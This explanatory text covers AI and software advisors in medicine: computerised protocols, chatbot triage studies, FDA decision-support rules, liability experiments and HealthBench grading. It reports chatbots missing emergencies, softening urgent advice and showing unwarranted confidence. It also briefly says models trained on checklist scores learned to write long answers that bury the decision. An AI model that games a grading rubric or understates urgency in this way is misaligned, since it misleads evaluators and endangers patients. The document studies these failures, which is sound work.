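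Prompt antibiotics are a safer commitment than the protocol was. They treat the infection itself, a nurse can give them through an ordinary drip, and doctors can stop them if tests come back negative. The uncertainty is about how much an hour's delay matters, and Prescott and colleagues doubt that large trials of antibiotic timing are feasible, partly for ethical reasons. An error in the one-hour deadline could therefore last longer than the error in the 2008 targets did.

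An AI advisor trained on the 2008 guidelines would have confidently recommended the targets, and graders using those guidelines would have marked its answers correct. How well agreement with a guideline measures *p*, the chance that a recommendation is right, depends on how accurate the guideline is.

### Instructions that clinicians can decline

Even with a sound guideline, the clinician at the bedside still has work to do. *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments and Evidence-Based Strategies* (Morosan, Popa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guideline, which supports a decision, from a protocol, which prescribes a sequence of actions. It cites a study of 618 hospitals in which only 19% of sepsis patients received all of the campaign's three-hour package of care. Common reasons for such gaps include lack of knowledge, overload and crowding.

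Ordinary protocols can be vague. "Adjust the oxygen as needed", for example, leaves two nurses free to do different things. An *explicit computerised protocol* uses the patient's own measurements to produce one precise instruction. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011) gives a simple example: if blood oxygen saturation is below 88%, raise the oxygen setting by 10%. An *open-loop* system shows the instruction on a screen and the clinician decides whether to carry it out, while a *closed-loop* system changes the setting itself.

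Alan Morris, a critical-care physician in Utah, and his colleagues have developed open-loop protocols for intensive care since the 1980s, in which the clinician either accepts each instruction or declines it with a reason. *An electronic protocol for translation of research results to clinical practice* describes their system for setting insulin doses. Clinicians followed 95% of 21,325 instructions from a research version at one hospital, and 92% of 109,458 when seven hospitals used the system in ordinary care.

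These rates are far above the 44% of decisions in which family doctors accepted a single alternative painkiller. Differences between the tasks probably matter. An insulin dose is a small step, the next blood test soon shows whether it worked, and the hospital has already chosen the goal. Clinicians in the seven hospitals still departed from the instructions almost 9,000 times, so they were not following them blindly. We can't tell from the rates alone whether those were the instructions they should have rejected.

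Refusals are useful because clinicians state their reasons. A nurse may know that a patient is about to stop eating before surgery, which would make the next insulin dose too high. If many clinicians decline the same instruction for the same reason, the designers can add the missing fact to the rule. Jouvet and colleagues argue that experts should collect and analyse every refusal, and noted in 2011 that the commercial ventilator systems they reviewed had no way to do this.

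In 2021, Morris, Stagg and colleagues proposed the name *eActions* for protocols that lead different clinicians to the same action when they have the same information about a patient. They limit the idea to treatments with credible evidence of benefit, and expect it to reduce unwarranted variation and help hospitals learn from their results. The limit is important because clinicians who follow the same protocol can repeat a mistake as consistently as they repeat good practice. For example, programmers could have turned the 2001 sepsis targets into fully explicit instructions whether or not the targets helped patients.

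There is less evidence that such systems help patients than that clinicians follow them. The Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Computerized intravenous insulin algorithm virtually eliminates severe hypoglycemia across 19 hospitals* (2026) reports that severe episodes of low blood sugar were 98% less common with computerised dosing than with a paper protocol. The study reviewed three years of records and did not assign patients at random, so other differences in care may explain some of the drop, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

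Software can also apply a good protocol badly. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined a protocol for taking patients off ventilators. The hospital's record system encoded the protocol so rigidly that clinicians who had followed it had to take extra steps to get credit. Designers who mistook missing credits for refusals to follow the protocol would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

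## Chatbots advising the public on urgent symptoms

Clinicians can decline an instruction because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually have no medical training to judge the answer with. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. That decision is a form of *triage*, which means working out how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. *Under-triage* is advice that is less urgent than the person needs, and *over-triage* is advice that is more urgent.

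### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what level of care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

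The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

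| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

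On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 68.6% when a participant described it. Participants using the chatbots then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had mentioned one. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which participants got right 43.0% of the time overall.

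The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Their skill at picking from a list, *q* in the commit-or-list rule, was at most about one half.

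Naming a single condition would have helped only if the chatbot could rank its suggestions well. If its first suggestion was no more accurate than the others, people who always accepted it would have been right about 34% of the time, roughly as often as they actually were.

The trial cannot show what effect the length of the lists had, because the researchers did not randomise it. A chatbot may have suggested more conditions when the user's description was vague, and a vague description makes any answer less reliable. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. A chatbot that committed to one answer would have lacked the same information.

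The participants were also acting, so they were not in pain or afraid. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and far more capable models have replaced those in the trial. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems.

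Better questioning and clearer advice might solve the problem where more medical knowledge may not, since the 2024 models already had most of the knowledge these scenarios required. Developers will need to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

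### Committing on the action but not the diagnosis

One scenario described a student who suddenly developed a severe headache at the cinema, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Two participants described the case to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that participant to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

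An advisor can give the right advice about such a headache without knowing its cause. In this invented example, the advisor has heard all four symptoms and considers four explanations.

| Possible cause | Probability | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 55% | Rest at home |
| Another harmless headache | 15% | Rest at home |
| Bleeding around the brain | 20% | Get emergency care now |
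| Meningitis | 10% | Get emergency care now |

If the advisor commits to the most likely diagnosis, it will say "migraine", and the person will probably rest at home. If it lists all four possible causes, the person has to know which ones are dangerous. But the two dangerous causes both require emergency care, so the advisor can add their probabilities to get a 30% chance that the person needs it.

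Suppose emergency care does 49 times as much good for someone who needs it as an unnecessary trip does harm. The action threshold, the probability of need above which the advisor should recommend emergency care, is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If the probability is 30%, the advisor should commit to one recommendation: "Call an ambulance now. This may be harmless, but it could be a bleed around the brain, and a hospital has to check." Of every 100 people given this advice, about 70 would turn out not to have needed it, but it would still have been the right advice for all 100, given what the advisor knew.

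Emergency dispatchers do the same when they start CPR instructions before anyone knows why the person collapsed. This works only when the dangerous explanations call for the same action, and the two kinds of stall that ice can cause in an aircraft call for different ones.

The participant who left out the word "suddenly" should probably have received the same instruction. Even if a gradual onset halved the chance of an emergency to 15%, that would still be far above the threshold. The chatbot should have asked about the onset, but the symptoms it already had were enough to justify emergency care.

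### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers in New York began testing it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors sorted the cases into four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers submitted each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms.

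ChatGPT Health made most of its mistakes in the most and least urgent cases. It under-triaged patients in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by recommending a scheduled appointment and never by sending them to the emergency department. It was right in 93.0% of responses about patients who could wait weeks.

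The emergency figure comes from only four cases, which covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health did not understate the urgency in any of its 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB that it handled textbook emergencies well but often misjudged how long a patient could wait when time was a factor.

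Some errors suggest that the chatbot's threshold for recommending more urgent care is too high. In one asthma case, it noted that carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the doctors considered both urgent and emergency care acceptable, the chatbot chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

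According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI objected to the test's design, saying that people are meant to use the tool in a continuing conversation, with follow-up questions and added context. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get worse results, because they give less complete information than the written cases did. The Oxford trial supports their point about missing information, but a chatbot that asks good questions could recover some of what users leave out.

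### How the answer format changes the result

In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and was told not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these constraints affected the results. It tested six other advanced models, but not ChatGPT Health, on one version of each of the 60 cases, in several formats.

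| Format | Right level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Given the same wording from the patient, the models appeared to miss more than twice as many emergencies when they answered in prose. But every prose answer counted as a miss fell into the 24-to-48-hour category, and many included advice to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The AI judges scored only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as less than an emergency.

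In this answer, a meter reading determines what the patient should do, and there is a default for someone without a meter, so it is a recommendation rather than a list of options. An advisor can commit in this way when the person can check the condition quickly. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model did not know.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe and did not accept that the asthma case was necessarily an emergency. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a real change in the models' advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. The results weaken the claim that chatbots miss half of emergencies, but they do not show that the prose advice would get patients to hospital in time.

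### Softer advice in conversation

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a much larger set of cases. It tested 12 models on 527 cases, each with a single agreed level of care, using the same four levels as the ChatGPT Health study. Each model chose a level directly and also answered each case in ordinary conversation. An AI judge decided which level the conversational answer communicated.

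The table shows five of the models and the average for all 12.

| | Over-triage, direct choice | Under-triage, direct choice | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |
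| Average of 12 models | 17.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 23.8% |

Every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. These rates are shares of all 527 cases, about half of them emergencies, so they can't be compared with the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, which is a share of emergencies alone. When choosing directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 2 of 262 emergencies.

In emergencies, the model often began with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the reasons for going to hospital. It had often chosen the emergency level when asked directly, so the problem was partly how it presented its advice. A developer could address this by having the model choose the level of care first and then open its answer with that action.

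These results depend on how the judge classified each answer. Among the answers the human reviewers could classify, it agreed with one reviewer on 75% and with the other on 84%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 73%. Nobody tested how patients would interpret these answers. A frightened reader might act on the hospital warning even if it came last, or might stop reading before reaching it.

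Linzmayer and colleagues also examined 217 cases on which emergency physicians disagreed. They pooled repeated answers from three leading models, and in 91.2% of the cases more than half of the pooled answers agreed on one level, whereas the physicians' judgements were far more divided. The models therefore showed more confidence than the evidence supported. They also leaned towards more urgent care than the physicians, which may be reasonable when missing an emergency is the worse mistake.

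Older and more specialised tools also under-triage and over-triage patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage of 8% to 29%, though the studies defined these errors differently. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's online symptom checker missed one of five emergencies by advising a call with a nurse for an eye condition that can cause blindness. ChatGPT and Gemini caught all five but over-triaged a kidney infection.

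### When one question is better

Sometimes the advisor knows too little to choose an action. Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" GPT-5.5 told the user to sit down, gave a dozen warning signs that would justify calling an ambulance, and listed common causes before asking four questions. The researchers thought it should have just asked for the missing information and included a brief safety precaution.

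A question is worth asking only if an answer could change the action, which is also the reasoning behind Pauker and Kassirer's rule for ordering a test. In an invented example, 1,000 people tell a chatbot only that their head really hurts, and 10 of them need emergency care. If the chatbot asked whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, 40 people would say yes, including 8 of the 10 who need emergency care. As before, missing an emergency is as bad as 49 unnecessary trips.

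| Advice | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary trips | Total harm, counted in unnecessary trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest at home | 10 | 0 | 490 |
| Get emergency care now | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Ask, then send those who say yes | 2 | 32 | 130 |

Asking the question is much better than giving either instruction because the answers fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold. The chance of an emergency is 20% for people who say yes and about 0.2% for those who say no. Resting at home would be the better advice for the group only if the delay removed more than 90% of the value of treatment for the eight emergencies. For the person with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, however, the chance of an emergency is well above 2% whatever they answer, so the chatbot should give the instruction without asking.

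Models often recommend care when they should first ask a question. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models at 269 points in reconstructed conversations. The right response at each point was to ask a question, advise self-care, recommend routine care or recommend urgent care. When the right response was a question, the models asked one only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend routine care too soon. With the same instruction, the models missed between 9.8% and 56.9% of urgent cases and recommended urgent care unnecessarily in 0.5% to 16.5% of other cases.

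The test may slightly understate how often models ask questions, because it limited each answer to about 225 words. That limit may have affected 14% of the answers the models gave without the short instruction, and an answer that put its questions last could have lost them.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 points from the same collection. Each model assigned a probability to each of the four actions, and the researchers treated the action with the highest probability as the model's choice. Jev, the study's main model, is built for this kind of decision, and the other four are general-purpose models.

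| Model | Recognised that a question was needed | Recognised an urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3 of 37 | 22 of 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 3 of 37 | 22 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 37 | 24 of 26 |
| GPT Luna | 4 of 37 | 25 of 26 |
| GPT Sol | 10 of 37 | 26 of 26 |

The models therefore under-triaged 0% to 15% of urgent cases. In a second test, on conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, they missed 1% to 6% of emergencies and sent up to 4% of non-emergencies for immediate care. When the need for emergency care depended on missing facts, they recommended it immediately in 12% to 35% of cases.

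The researchers then asked Jev separately whether it had enough information to recommend any kind of care. It recognised 36 of the 37 points where a question was needed, but it also called for an unnecessary question at 53 or 54 of the other 98, depending on how it gave its answer. A stricter cutoff caught 26 of the 37, with 15 unnecessary questions. A developer could set the cutoff by urgency, accepting more questions about a mild rash than about chest pain.

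The probabilities were not reliable enough to use directly in a rule for when to commit to one recommendation. Jev's confidence in its chosen action differed from its accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, and even the best-calibrated general-purpose model was off by 13. A developer would need to correct the probabilities using cases with known answers before comparing them with an action threshold.

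People seem willing to answer questions before getting advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 163 participants, who valued a chatbot's questions even when these delayed its answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, participants rated a chatbot designed to ask for context as more helpful than an ordinary one. These participants were asking about their own health concerns, but people in an emergency may be less patient.

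High ratings from users also don't show that the advice was good. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot with a structured method for preparing people for medical appointments did better than the same model with minimal instructions. But participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with those of clinicians who reviewed the conversations.

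Studies of urgent symptoms have mostly scored a model's single answer to a fixed message, so asking a good question doesn't improve its score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so a model can ask questions and receive answers before researchers score its final advice.

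## US device rules and liability

Whether software recommends one option or lists several can help determine if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. If it does, the company may need FDA clearance or approval before selling the software. The form of the answer may also affect whom people blame when a patient is harmed.

### The exemption in the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The statute, available on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, exempts software that supports clinical decisions if its maker intends it to meet four criteria:

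1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
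4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, because the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

None of the criteria mentions lists, single recommendations or emergencies. FDA's positions on those come from its interpretation of criteria 3 and 4.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a company can't exempt a symptom checker for the public by making it list options.

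### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA set out its interpretation in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* is a transcript of the 2022 version, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the revision.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Meets criterion 3 if the decision is not urgent | Meets criterion 3 |
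| One specific output or instruction | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical use | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |
| Reviewing the basis of the advice | The maker should describe the software's logic or methods, its data and how well it performed in tests | The maker should describe the general approach in suitable detail, the data and the test results, with the most relevant information first |

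FDA removed urgency from criterion 3, but urgency still counts under criterion 4, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials. FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device, so urgency can still make software a device.

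The larger change affects software that gives a single recommendation for a non-urgent decision. In 2022, FDA treated even a disease risk score as a specific output that failed criterion 3. It still treats risk scores this way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that, for example, predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

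FDA's examples suggest that the condition "only one option is clinically appropriate" is looser than it sounds. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors could probably defend more than one choice for many such patients. Another is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An advisor that was 70% sure of its top diagnosis would not meet that description, although the commit-or-list rule can favour committing at 70%.

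A list does not guarantee an exemption either. In both versions, FDA gives the example of software that ranks treatments for depression but does not provide the full studies behind the ranking or show which of them best match the patient. The decision is not urgent and the output is a list, but the software is a device because the doctor can't check the basis of the advice.

### Law, guidance and enforcement discretion

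The four criteria are law, but FDA's interpretation of them is guidance that does not bind the agency or the public. A company may take a different approach if it satisfies the statute. Most companies would probably still follow the guidance because it indicates which products FDA intends to pursue.

*Enforcement discretion* gives a company less security than the exemption does. FDA still considers software that makes a single recommendation a device, and says only that it does not intend to enforce the requirements. It could change that policy by revising the guidance. FDA proposed discretion policies in a 2019 draft, and *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022) confirms that it left them out of the 2022 version.

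FDA can also take away the exemption itself, but the statute makes this harder. The agency must find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order. It must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions the statute did not require and discouraged innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, object that FDA issued the revised guidance without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes that were more than minor.

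### A sepsis advisor under both versions

Suppose a company sells software that reads a patient's records and advises doctors on sepsis. In the emergency department, it helps them decide whether to give antibiotics at once. The next day, when the patient is stable and the laboratory has identified the bacteria, it helps them choose a more targeted drug. At either stage, the company could make the software recommend one option or list several.

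| Version of the advisor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm: "Probable sepsis. Give antibiotics now." | Device (fails criteria 3 and 4) | Device (fails criteria 3 and 4) |
| Emergency list of possible diagnoses and treatments | Device (fails criteria 3 and 4) | Device (fails criterion 4) |
| Next day, one antibiotic | Device (fails criterion 3) | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is appropriate |
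| Next day, ranked list of antibiotics | Exempt | Exempt |

The last two rows assume that the software explains the basis of its advice well enough to meet criterion 4. The alarm for sepsis or stroke is FDA's own example of a device, while the other rows are based on FDA's general tests. Software that also analysed a continuous signal from a heart monitor would fail criterion 1 and be a device in every row.

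Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the revision, includes two stroke advisors: software that uses a radiologist's report to advise whether to start a particular drug, and software that advises whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Both were classed as devices in 2022 and still are. Their specific advice on an urgent decision makes them devices, since neither analyses the scan itself.

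### FDA's reason and an objection to it

The FDA based its 2022 position on *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It argued that this bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list, because the user is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without considering other information. It also argued that urgency makes the bias worse. The 2026 version keeps the argument about urgency but drops the one about single answers.

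Experiments give some support to the argument FDA dropped. In Le and colleagues' study of house prices, people who saw the model's answer followed more of its mistakes than people who saw only evidence, but also missed fewer of its correct predictions. FDA's argument covers only the harm from accepting wrong advice, so it can't establish which format leads to better decisions overall.

Although the rules favour lists, they do not directly push companies to use them in emergencies, when people have the least time to read them. As the sepsis example shows, a company that replaced its emergency alarm with a list would still be selling a device, so it would gain no exemption. In 2022 the rules gave companies an incentive to list options for decisions that could wait, where a list does the least harm, and the 2026 revision weakened that incentive.

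The rules could still indirectly encourage lists in emergencies. A company might sell a list-based product for routine use, knowing that some doctors will also use it in emergencies, or it might use one design for both settings to save money. The boundary between the settings also isn't always clear. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* points out that the 2022 version did not define a "time-critical decision". FDA's newer example of a 24-hour prediction suggests that the three-hour investigation of possible sepsis would count as urgent, but it does not establish where the boundary lies.

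Companies may also avoid giving urgent advice altogether because meeting the device requirements is expensive. But there is a good argument for outside review of such products, because when a doctor has no time to check an instruction, someone else should establish beforehand how often it is right. Device regulation also doesn't prevent a product from committing to one recommendation. A defibrillator analyses the heart's electrical signal, so it could not qualify for the exemption however it presented its advice, and its designers chose to give the rescuer one instruction at a time.

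### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Companies and doctors may also choose cautious wording because they fear lawsuits. Experiments with potential US jurors suggest that rejecting AI advice can be riskier for doctors than following it, although doctors have often assumed that following unusual AI advice would expose them to more blame.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined how ordinary people judge a doctor whose decision has harmed a patient. The researchers gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every scenario, so the researchers could isolate how the advice and the doctor's response affected blame.

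In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarise the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable if the doctors reject AI recommendations. They also note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so findings about lay jurors may not apply there.

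Research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University suggested that people consider radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it (described in Garris, *Fault Lines*, 2025). The AI's correct answer may make the mistake look easier to avoid.

How a radiologist uses the AI's answer also affects how people judge liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were almost 50% more likely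 to side with the patient when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of losing the case to nearly 75%.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggested that telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can reduce the blame on the radiologist. Giving an error rate is more useful than a vague disclaimer because it also helps the doctor decide how much weight to give the AI's answer.

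Participants in these studies judged short written cases, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and lawyers from both sides and then deliberates. The AI in the radiology experiments also correctly flagged an abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who had received a list of possibilities. A doctor who overlooks the third item on a list might seem less careless than one who dismisses a clear warning. But a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, which gives a patient's lawyer more opportunities to argue that the doctor ignored it.

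If jurors do punish doctors for rejecting an AI's advice, doctors have a reason to follow a single recommendation even when they think it is wrong, which would increase over-reliance. Some clinicians who used the trauma display already worried about legal trouble from overruling an AI.

### Blame as a motive for hedging

*Defensive medicine* is care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, such as a scan they think the patient doesn't need. Hedged wording can protect them too. A radiologist who writes "a small bleed cannot be excluded" on nearly every report has some protection if a bleed turns up later, but the phrase barely helps the doctor who reads it.

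Whether a hedge is defensive depends on whether it appears more often in wrong reports than in right ones. Suppose 5% of a radiologist's reports are wrong. If the radiologist hedges 60% of the wrong reports and 20% of the right ones, a hedged report has a 13.6% chance of being wrong and an unhedged report has a 2.6% chance, so the reader can use the hedges to decide which reports to check. If the radiologist hedges 80% of both kinds, every report has a 5% chance of being wrong, hedged or not.

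Doctors worry about liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting more than 52%. In a European survey, 41% of radiologists expected to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the doctor to be blamed for trusting a machine: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

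These surveys measure how much doctors worry about lawsuits, but not how they word their reports. To show that fear of lawsuits causes hedging, researchers would need to compare reports from doctors who face different legal risks and check whether the doctors hedge more on the kinds of findings they more often get wrong.

An advisor's maker could have a similar motive. The table breaks down the results for the novice in the earlier commit-or-list example.

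| Outcome for a novice | Advisor commits | Advisor lists |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the right action | 70% | 66.5% |
| Fails because the advice did not include the right action | 30% | 5% |
| Fails although the right action was on the list | – | 28.5% |

Listing options makes the novice slightly more likely to fail, but the advice itself is clearly wrong in only 5% of cases, compared with 30% when the advisor commits to one recommendation. This is because most of the failures with a list look like the novice's own mistakes. A company that wanted to avoid blame could therefore prefer the list, even if it knew that committing would help more people.

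This calculation shows that developers could have a motive, but it doesn't show that they act on it. In the juror experiments, people judged doctors, and in the surveys, doctors described their worries. Neither examined how AI companies decide what their products should say. The drone experiment is some evidence against the idea that committing attracts blame, since participants who could select only one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible for the crash.

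Developers might also produce hedged answers without meaning to protect themselves, for example if their training methods reward long answers that cover every possibility. The 2026 revision can help test whether regulation matters. If the 2022 guidance caused companies to list options, single recommendations should become more common in products for decisions that can wait, where FDA has relaxed enforcement, but not in products for emergencies.

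## Checklist grading of medical answers

Developers often grade health answers with checklists. The best known is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. Some of its criteria reward giving a clear instruction early. But when researchers trained models on checklist scores, the models learned to write long answers that made the decision hard to find.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

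HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. National Law Review's *HealthBench* counts 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation. The conversations fall into seven themes. One is emergency referrals, which tests whether the model recognises urgent cases and sends people to the right care. Another is responding under uncertainty, which tests whether it expresses doubt when the facts are unclear or the evidence is weak.

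Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring:

1. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for things an answer should not do.
2. Another AI model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets.
3. A program adds up the points for those criteria and divides by the total of all the positive points. A result below zero counts as zero.

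The original judge was GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

In one emergency conversation, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. Under the criteria, an answer earns 10 points if its first one or two sentences tell the clinician to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never says to call for help. The table applies these criteria to four invented answers.

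| Answer | Points out of 25 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the call for help, then gives fluids and the dose | 25 | 100% |
| Gives fluids and the dose, with the call for help near the end | 15 | 60% |
| Opens with the call for help and stops | 10 | 40% |
| Gives fluids and the dose, but never says to call for help | 5 | 20% |

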